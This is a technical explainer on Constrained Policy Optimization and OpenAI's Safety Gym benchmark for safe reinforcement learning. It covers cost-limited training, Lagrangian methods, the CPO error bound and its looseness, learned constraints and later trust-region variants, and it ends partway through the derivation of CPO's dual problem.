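# Constrained Policy Optimization and the Safety Gym Benchmark for Safe Reinforcement Learning

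## Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published in 2017, is an algorithm that trains a neural network to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behaviour near or below a set limit. Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 for testing such algorithms. Both belong to safe reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn by trial and error in settings where some errors are unacceptable.

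### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement-learning problem has an agent, such as the program controlling a robot, and an environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, written $\pi$. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs probabilities over the possible actions, so the same state can lead to different actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

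Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. When a task has no natural end, researchers usually discount: they multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. The expected discounted return of a policy is

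$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $\tau$ is one run of states and actions and the expectation averages over the runs that the policy would produce.

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to identify which actions were better than usual. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the policy, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of the action. If a robot's expected return from its current state is 10, and turning left first would raise it to 12, turning left has an advantage of 2, and the algorithm makes that action more probable.

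How much more probable is a delicate matter. The advantages come from data that the old policy gathered, and the new policy will visit other states, where the estimates may be wrong. Neural-network policies can collapse after a single bad update, a known weakness that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give as a reason for limiting the size of each step. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm from 2015, sets such a limit. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it looks for the next one by approximately solving

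$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The quantity on the left is a surrogate that scores the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visited (their distribution is $d^{\pi_k}$), because the algorithm has data only for those states. The KL divergence on the right measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical; the bar marks an average over states. All policies within the distance $\delta$ make up the trust region. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, is designed to keep updates similarly small with ordinary gradient steps and safeguards that take less computation, such as stopping an update early.

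### Safe exploration and the constrained problem

Nothing described so far stops the agent from doing damage while it learns a good policy. OpenAI's release post *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit someone working nearby. The safe exploration problem is that an agent learning by trial and error can cause harm during training, even if its final policy is safe. A barrier or an automatic shut-off would be enough for the arm, but OpenAI argued that such simple physical measures will not always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions.

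Training in a simulator avoids real-world harm, and in 2019 most reinforcement learning was done in simulation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change for tasks that involve people, because people are hard to simulate. They therefore called for algorithms that meet safety requirements both during and after training.

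The formal model they proposed as a standard is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a second signal to the ordinary problem. At each step the environment returns a cost $c_t$ alongside the reward, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on how much cost a policy may expect to incur:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right].$$

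Each kind of cost can have its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it meets every limit. Cost advantages are defined in the same way as reward advantages, so an action with a positive cost advantage has a higher expected cost than the policy's average action in that state. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), researchers often model safe reinforcement learning with cost limits like these.

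Achiam and colleagues discount the cost, as above. Ray and colleagues sum it without discounting over episodes of 1,000 steps and set $d = 25$. Their cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, so a policy meets the limit if it averages at most 25 unsafe steps per episode, even if some episodes have more.

### Why a limit and not a fixed penalty

A simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual. OpenAI illustrated the problem with this using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car maximizes its total by driving recklessly. The designer wants an acceptable collision rate but has to specify a fine, and has no ready way to work out which fine will produce that rate.

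Achiam and colleagues showed that a small change in the penalty coefficient can greatly change what a policy learns. In their Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost when it leaves a safe zone narrower than that circle. They trained it using TRPO with penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. With a coefficient of 1, the policies maximized reward but incurred massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 they minimized cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which was given a cost limit instead of a coefficient, reached a trade-off between reward and cost.

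The sweep tried only three coefficients, and a value between 1 and 5 might have worked. Finding it would have taken more training runs, each with its own unsafe episodes. For some problems, no such value exists. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, gives the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, where the constraint is just met. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. This function is concave on the interval for every $c$, so its minimum is always at one end. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare but gives the worst possible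 value of the objective. No $c$ gives the solution in between. Ant-Circle behaved similarly, but the 2017 experiment does not show whether its trade-off has this shape or the sweep was too coarse.

Even where a good penalty coefficient exists, finding it takes extra training. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, at least half of a network's parameters must be set to zero. A bisection search over penalty coefficients needs seven full training runs to achieve this, while a constrained method needs one. The example is a classification task, so the count is weak evidence about robots, but the underlying problem is the same: a coefficient sets the exchange rate between two quantities and only indirectly determines the level of either. Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold. For example, a designer who would accept a few more collisions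 for much faster trips doesn't need a limit.

### Letting training set the penalty

A Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts its size during training. It combines reward and constraint in one expression,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

and improves the policy to raise $L$ while it moves the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to lower it. In practice the algorithm measures the cost of the current policy and then updates

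$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

In an illustrative example, the limit is 25, the multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01. If the current policy averages a cost of 65 per episode, it is 40 over the limit, and the multiplier rises to $0.5 + 0.01 \times 40 = 0.9$. A shortcut through a danger zone that gains 0.7 in reward and incurs a cost of 1 was worth $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ before the update, so training favoured it, but it is now worth $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, so training will discourage it. If the average cost then falls to 15, the multiplier drops to $0.9 + 0.01 \times (15 - 25) = 0.8$, and training penalises cost slightly less.

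The weakness of this method is that the multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a method of this type, which they call primal-dual optimization. On Ant-Circle, the primal-dual method kept costs roughly acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and costs spiked faster than the multiplier could adjust. In tasks with a simple point-shaped robot, starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept costs within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

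*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the algorithm does not jump straight to the best multiplier for the current policy. With the policy held fixed at an average cost $c$, the expression to minimize is $\lambda(d - c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$. Its minimum is at zero if the policy is under the limit and at the largest permitted value if it is over, so the penalty would swing between zero and its maximum even with perfect cost estimates. Small steps reduce the swing but cause the delay. They can also fail to converge. Ramirez and colleagues note that the plain method does not converge on the cosine problem, and they had to damp the multiplier to reach the right answer. CPO instead computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update.

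### The argument over constraints

Ray and colleagues also preferred limits for a broader reason: constraints match the approach of system safety engineers, who identify hazards and keep the system away from them. A single reward function mixes the safety requirement with the task, so the designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. Even a penalty that yields a safe final policy does not address safety during training. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit $d$ marks that point, and methods that only balance several objectives have no standard equivalent.

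The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that somebody still has to write the cost function. A reward function that looks correct can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, and so can a badly written cost function, for instance one that leaves out some kind of harm. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning only moves the specification problem from one function to another. The objection also applies outside toy tasks. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over, a rule that is easy to state but hard to write as a formula.

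Ray and colleagues accepted that hand-written specifications can fail, but replied that costs can be learned from human data with the same techniques used to learn reward functions. They also conjectured that splitting instructions into "do" and "don't" would make the safety part easier to learn and to reuse. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use when a robot switches to building something else, but a cost for striking a human still applies.

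Later work gives the reply some support. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learned constraints from demonstrations by an agent that obeyed them, and report that the constraints transferred to agents with different bodies or different rewards. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) tested transfer to a different body on a navigation task. A cost function learned from feedback on Point, a simple robot that moves in a plane, was used unchanged to train the four-legged Doggo with a Lagrangian version of PPO. Under a cost limit of 40, Doggo reached an average return of 1.20 with a cost of 37.3, compared with a return of 1.45 and a cost of 40.9 when trained with the environment's true cost function. The result rests on three training runs per condition, and because the task stayed the same, it is better evidence for transfer to new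 robots than to new tasks.

Transferring learned constraints to new tasks is harder because demonstrations of a single task are ambiguous. A demonstrator who never enters a corner of the room may be obeying a rule or may have had no reason to go there. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) extends constraint learning to demonstrations of several tasks in a shared environment. On some control tasks, it recovers the true constraints when the candidate constraints come from a restricted class.

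Researchers are still discussing whether learned constraints have to stay separate from the reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that its constraint-learning method guarantees safety and that inferring a reward function alone cannot. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the constraint could go into the reward to simplify the learning problem, and they find a trade-off between simplicity and generalizability. So the 2019 reply holds up as a claim about what is possible. The specification problem remains, though, because a learned cost can also be wrong, and a policy trained on a wrong cost can be unsafe even if it stays under the limit.

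Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel presented CPO at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. All four were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Abbeel was also at OpenAI. Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei released the Safety Gym benchmark at OpenAI on 21 November 2019 and used it to test CPO.

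## What the CPO theorem guarantees

CPO computes each new policy from data collected with the old one, so it has to estimate the new policy's cost. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far the true cost can exceed this estimate and derived two updates from it. The first keeps every policy within the cost limit but takes very small steps. The second takes larger steps but may exceed the limit by a bounded amount, and CPO approximates this second update. With the settings of their 2017 experiments, the bound on the excess can be larger than any cost the agent could incur.

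### A bound on the new policy's cost

Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $\pi'$ a candidate to replace it. Their expected discounted costs differ by exactly

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This is the cost version of a formula for returns that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage under the old policy, $\pi'(a|s)$ is the probability that the new policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later steps counting for less. The double sum is the average extra cost of the new policy's actions over the old policy's in the states the new policy visits. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ turns this per-step average into a total, because the discount weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

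CPO's surrogate, like TRPO's, uses the states visited by the old policy rather than the new one, so it can be wrong. Suppose a robot's old policy enters a narrow corridor in 10% of runs and its new policy does so in 20%. The new policy also drives faster in the corridor, which adds an expected cost of 5 each time it enters. Ignoring discounting, the speeding adds $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ to the true expected cost per run, but the surrogate uses the old frequency and adds only $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

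Corollary 2 of the 2017 paper limits this error:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a) \;+\; \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\right].$$

The first term on the right is the surrogate, which the algorithm can estimate. The second is the largest possible error. It contains the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in a state. If the only actions are turning left and turning right, and the probability of turning left changes from 0.5 under the old policy to 0.6 under the new one, the distance is 0.1. The bound uses this distance averaged over the states the old policy visits.

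The remaining quantity is

$$\epsilon_C = \max_s \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right|.$$

If the new policy chooses one action in some state and the old policy chooses every action after that, the expected cost changes by some amount. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest such change, up or down, over all states. Corollary 1 gives the matching bound for return. Its error term has a minus sign, so the true return can fall short of its surrogate by at most the size of that term.

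### Why the bound holds

The proof first expresses the error in terms of the states visited. The exact formula and the surrogate use the same cost advantages and differ only in how they weight the states. Their gap is therefore a sum over states, in which each term multiplies a change in visiting frequency by an expected cost advantage. No expected cost advantage exceeds $\epsilon_C$ in size, so the gap is at most

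$$\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\,\left\|d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\right\|_1,$$

where the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in frequency.

It remains to show that two similar policies visit similar states. A change in action probabilities first changes where the agent is one step later. Averaged over the old policy's states, this disturbance is at most twice the average total variation distance. It then carries forward through every later step, but discounting shrinks it by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the initial disturbance. With one more factor of $\gamma$ for the delay of a step, this gives

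$$\left\|d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\right\|_1 \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\right].$$

Substituting this into the earlier expression gives Corollary 2. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ is squared because both the shift in visited states and the extra cost the agent incurs in those states build up over the horizon.

Achiam and colleagues believed the second step was new. Earlier bounds, including the one behind TRPO, used the largest difference between the policies in any state. An algorithm cannot measure that maximum because it never visits most states, but it can estimate the average difference over the states in its data. In practice, TRPO already limited an average, and the new bound justified doing so.

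TRPO and CPO measure the difference between policies by KL divergence, so one conversion remains. Pinsker's inequality states that $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, and after averaging over states the error term becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)}.$$

Both corollaries are special cases of Theorem 1, which holds for any function $f$ of the state. Let $\delta_f(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma f(s') - f(s)$, where $R$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Then

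$$\left|\,J(\pi') - J(\pi) - \frac{L_f(\pi')}{1-\gamma}\right| \le \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_f}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)[s]\right],$$

$$L_f(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\bar{\delta}_f(s;\pi') - \bar{\delta}_f(s;\pi)\right],$$

where $\bar{\delta}_f(s;\pi)$ is the average of $\delta_f$ in state $s$ when $\pi$ picks the action, and $\epsilon_f$ is the largest absolute value of $\bar{\delta}_f(s;\pi')$ over all states. Setting $f$ to the old policy's value function turns $\delta_f$, on average, into the advantage and gives Corollary 1. Using costs in place of rewards gives Corollary 2. If $f$ were the new policy's value function, $\epsilon_f$ would be zero and the estimate exact, but computing that function for every candidate would be too expensive. The error term is therefore the price of judging a new policy by the old policy's values.

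Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight only in the sense that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. They do not show that any environment comes close to the bounds' worst case when the policies differ.

### A safe update and the update CPO approximates

The most direct use of the corollaries is to build the worst-case error into the optimization problem. The penalized update solves

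$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] - \alpha\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] + \beta\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)} \le d.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be large enough to cover the worst-case error for every candidate policy. The left side of the constraint is then an upper bound on the new policy's true cost, so any solution meets the limit. The return cannot fall either, because the current policy is a candidate with a score of zero. The best candidate therefore scores at least zero, and its score is a lower bound on the gain in return (up to a positive factor). If the first policy is feasible, every later policy is feasible.

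The difficulty is that $\beta$ can be very large. Corollary 2 sets it to $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 1,690 when $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.03$. If the cost limit is 10 and the current cost is 8, a candidate that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged has a slack of 2 for the penalty, so its KL divergence can be at most $(2/1690)^2$, or about 0.0000014. The trust region in the 2017 experiments allowed 0.01, about 7,000 times as much. The penalty in the objective can even stop learning altogether. For small steps, the expected gain and the square root of the KL divergence both grow in proportion to the step, so if a fixed $\alpha$ is large enough, the best candidate is the current policy, and return is non-decreasing only because the policy stays the same.

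Achiam and colleagues therefore removed both penalties and restored TRPO's fixed trust region:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

This is the update that CPO approximates. It holds the surrogate cost to the limit and leaves the error unpenalized, so the true cost can be higher. Proposition 2 states how much higher:

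$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Proposition 1 gives the matching bound on lost return, where $\epsilon$ is the counterpart of $\epsilon_C$ for reward:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Over many updates, excess cost does not accumulate in the bound, because each update adds the predicted change in cost to the current policy's cost and compares the total with the same limit $d$. Return can keep falling, however, because Proposition 1 bounds the loss only relative to the previous policy.

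Proposition 1 also depends on the current policy being a candidate with a score of zero. This is always true in TRPO, but in CPO the current policy is a candidate only if it meets the cost limit. After a violation, the proof therefore no longer applies, and the update may have to reduce return. If the violation is large, there may be no policy in the trust region that satisfies the surrogate constraint. The update then has no solution, Proposition 2 does not apply, and the algorithm needs a separate recovery step.

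*Constrained Policy Optimization* claims "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" in its abstract, which matches Proposition 2. Its related work section makes the stronger claim that constraints are satisfied throughout training, which is true only of the penalized update.

### The bound with the 2017 settings

All the 2017 experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$. The permitted excess is then

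$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.995}{0.005^2}\,\epsilon_C \approx 5{,}630\,\epsilon_C.$$

An indicator cost is at most 1 per step, so the discounted cost cannot exceed $1/0.005 = 200$, even if the agent is unsafe at every step. With Ant-Circle's limit of 10, the bound is therefore informative only if $10 + 5{,}630\,\epsilon_C$ is below 200, which requires $\epsilon_C$ to be below about 0.034.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess drops from 5,630$\,\epsilon_C$ to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, but the highest possible cost also drops, to 100. For the same limit of 10, $\epsilon_C$ now has to be below about 0.064, so a shorter horizon helps, but by less than the drop in permitted excess alone would imply.

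The 2017 paper reports no values of $\epsilon_C$, and no experiment of this kind could measure it, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent never visits. A rough calculation shows how large it might be. The value in any state is at most the total variation distance there times the gap in expected future cost between the costliest and cheapest actions. If the KL divergence in that state is 0.01, the distance can be as large as 0.071. The gap can easily be 1 for an agent moving near hazards, where one wrong action can lead to one more unsafe step. In that case $\epsilon_C$ can reach 0.071 and the permitted excess about 400, twice the highest possible cost.

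The same calculation shows how small the KL divergence must be for the bound to be useful. If the divergence is at most $\delta$ in every state and the gap between actions is at most 1, the permitted excess is at most $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.995$, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.000025 to limit the excess to one unsafe step, which is 1/400 of the value used in the experiments.

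The bound is no more useful for short tasks, because the formula assumes the full discounted horizon. A Point-Gather episode lasted 15 steps, and the agent incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it collected, with at most eight bombs to collect. With a limit of 0.1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0014.

CPO did much better in practice than the bound requires. In the two tasks with the point robot, the cost settled almost exactly on the limit, but this is evidence about those tasks and not something the theorem guarantees. The theorem is useful in practice because it explains CPO's design. It shows that the surrogate is accurate for a small enough step and that the average KL divergence is a sensible measure of the step. Achiam's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restates the bounds without tightening them.

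Some competing methods have no such bound. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning, lists a worst-case bound on cost for CPO and for Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), which updates the policy to increase reward and then projects it back towards the limit. It notes that the Lagrangian version of TRPO has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint. This theoretical difference is not enough to predict which method will be safer at ordinary settings, where CPO's bound may be too loose to rule anything out.

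### What the theorem leaves out

Even if the theorem allowed only a small constraint violation, it would not rule out a few very high-cost episodes or visits to any particular state, because the constraint limits only the average cost.

The CPO theorem applies to discounted cost, while benchmarks limit undiscounted cost. Ray and colleagues' limit of 25 counts every unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode equally, whereas the theorem gives later steps less weight. A policy can therefore meet a discounted limit while far exceeding the undiscounted limit it was meant to match. For example, 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over the episode have a discounted cost of about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a designer might set the discounted limit at 2.5. A policy that is safe for the first 367 steps and unsafe for the remaining 633 would meet that limit, with a discounted cost of just under 2.5, despite taking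 about 25 times as many unsafe steps as the undiscounted limit allows.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) show in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the expected discounted cost equals the expected undiscounted cost up to a random stopping time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is like giving each run a 1% chance of ending after every step. Such runs last 100 steps on average, and only about one in 23,000 gets past step 1,000. A discounted limit is therefore a limit on the undiscounted cost of much shorter episodes. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the average length is 200 steps, still far below 1,000. The discounted and undiscounted limits agree more closely if unsafe events occur at a steady rate, because a designer can then convert one into the other.

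The guarantee also assumes that the initial policy already satisfies the constraints, because the penalized update only preserves safety. A network with random initial weights may well start above the limit.

Both propositions also assume exact costs and advantages, while a real algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes. In the Humanoid-Circle task, each update used 50,000 steps, or about 50 episodes at the maximum length of 1,000 steps. If the cost varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 50 episodes would have a standard error of 2.8, compared with a limit of 10. In the ant and humanoid tasks, one setting of the advantage estimator made the estimated cost gradient much too large, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. The practical algorithm adds further error by replacing the surrogate and the KL divergence with simpler approximations.

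Achiam and colleagues prove the theorem only for finite sets of states and actions. They did this for simplicity, although their robots have continuous states and actions. Each bound also compares only one policy with the next, so the theorem does not show that a long series of updates reaches the best safe policy or avoids settling on a poor one.

### Building the limit into the trust region

Later work addresses convergence and another weakness of CPO. CPO's trust region has the same shape wherever the policy is, so updates can move the policy straight toward the cost limit, and the constraint has no effect until an update would cross it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that this and noisy cost advantages make CPO oscillate around the limit. They overstate CPO's safety when they describe it as safe given infinite data, because exact estimates would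 remove the noise but not the error from the shift in visited states.

Their algorithm, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), changes the measure of distance between policies. Let $m$ be the margin between the current policy's cost and the limit, and let $x$ be the surrogate change in cost for a candidate. C-TRPO replaces the KL constraint with

$$\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + w\,B(x) \le \delta, \qquad B(x) = \phi(m - x) - \phi(m) + \phi'(m)\,x,$$

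where $w > 0$ is a weight and $\phi$ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep at zero. With $\phi(z) = -\log z$, one of the two functions they suggest, the extra term is $B = -\log(1 - x/m) - x/m$. An update that uses half the margin then adds 0.19, and one that uses 95% adds 2.05. Moving away from the limit by half the margin adds only 0.09. If $w = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, no update can use more than about 14% of the remaining margin, so the policy slows down as it approaches the limit. Their experiments use $\phi(z) = z \log z$ instead, for which the extra term stays finite up to the limit and is set to infinity beyond it.

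As $w$ goes to zero, the update approaches CPO's. For positive $w$, Milosevic and colleagues prove a bound on cost that, in the units used here, reads

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_C(\pi_k) + x + \frac{\sqrt{2\,(\delta - w\,B(x))}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error term is never larger than CPO's, and it is smaller whenever the update changes the surrogate cost. But an update with $x = 0$ has $B = 0$ for every $w$, so its error term is as large as before. CPO's bound therefore remains numerically weak under the new trust region, because at $\gamma = 0.995$ the possible error is still up to $5{,}630\,\epsilon_C$.

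The stronger results concern an idealized version in which the policy changes continuously instead of in steps. A policy that starts inside the safe set never leaves it, and its return converges to the highest return of any safe policy. The set of safe network parameters can have an irregular shape, with many places where the policy could get stuck, so the proof instead describes each policy by how often it produces each state-action pair. Expected return and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the safe policies form a convex set. The barrier keeps the policy inside this set, and because the objective is linear, every local maximum is also a global maximum.

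The assumptions are strict. States and actions must be finite, and every policy must have some chance of visiting every state. The parameters must be able to represent every possible policy, and small changes in them must be able to move the policy in every direction. A table with separate probabilities for each state meets these conditions, but a neural network of ordinary size controlling a robot with continuous movements generally does not. The result also assumes exact gradients. Milosevic and colleagues illustrated it by starting the method from ten safe policies in a problem with two states and two actions, and none of the paths crossed the limit.

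The version that runs on robots takes finite steps with estimated costs and can leave the safe set. When it does, it switches to a recovery step that reduces cost within an ordinary KL trust region. *CSPO* (2026), a later paper that restates the method, describes its updates near the limit as conservative but stable. Milosevic and colleagues did not analyse how the method behaves with finite data, but when they added noise to the cost estimates in a simulated ant task, the total excess cost over training rose with the noise level.

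## How CPO computes an update

Computing CPO's update exactly would take too much computation, because a policy network has thousands of parameters and the surrogate return and cost both depend on them in complicated ways. CPO therefore solves a simplified problem whose solution has a known formula, then checks the resulting step against the sampled data before accepting it.

### From sampled episodes to a simpler problem

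Every update starts with fresh data. The agent runs the current policy for a fixed number of time steps (50,000 or 100,000 in the 2017 experiments), and the algorithm records the states, actions, rewards and costs. It then estimates the excess,

$$c = J_C(\pi_k) - d,$$

which is negative if the policy is under the limit. It also estimates how the two surrogates respond to small changes in the policy's parameters $\theta$:

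$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t), \qquad b \approx \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}^C_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $\hat{A}_t$ and $\hat{A}^C_t$ are the estimated reward and cost advantages. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the recorded action more probable. An action that leads to more reward than usual shifts $g$ in that direction, and an action that leads to more cost than usual shifts $b$ in that direction.

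Let $x = \theta - \theta_k$ be the change in parameters. For small steps, the surrogate return changes by about $g^Tx$ and the surrogate cost by about $b^Tx$. The KL divergence needs a different approximation, because both its value and its gradient are zero at the current policy. Its leading term is the quadratic $\frac{1}{2}x^THx$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The simplified problem is then

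$$\max_x\; g^Tx \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^Tx \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^THx \le \delta.$$

Geometrically, the trust region becomes an ellipsoid centred on the current parameters, and the cost limit becomes a flat boundary with the safe policies on one side. CPO looks for the point furthest in the direction $g$ that is inside the ellipsoid and on the safe side of the boundary.

### Solving for the step

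For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g = (1, 0)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $\delta = 0.02$. The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.2. Raising the first parameter increases both return and cost, while raising the second increases only cost. The policy's cost is 0.1 below the limit, so $c = -0.1$.

TRPO, which has no cost constraint, would take the step $(0.2, 0)$, raising the cost by 0.2 and putting the policy 0.1 over the limit. CPO takes the step $(0.182, -0.082)$, which still raises the first parameter but lowers the second to offset part of the cost increase. This step ends exactly on the linearized limit and achieves 91% of TRPO's increase in return.

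To find such a step when there are thousands of parameters, CPO solves the dual problem, in which the unknowns are two multipliers: $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost limit. Given their values, the step is

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

The multiplier $\nu$ is the price of cost in units of return, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. With the abbreviations $q = g^TH^{-1}g$, $r = g^TH^{-1}b$ and $s = b^TH^{-1}b$, the dual problem is

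$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \nu \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{2\lambda}\left(q - 2\nu r + \nu^2 s\right) + \lambda\delta - \nu c.$$

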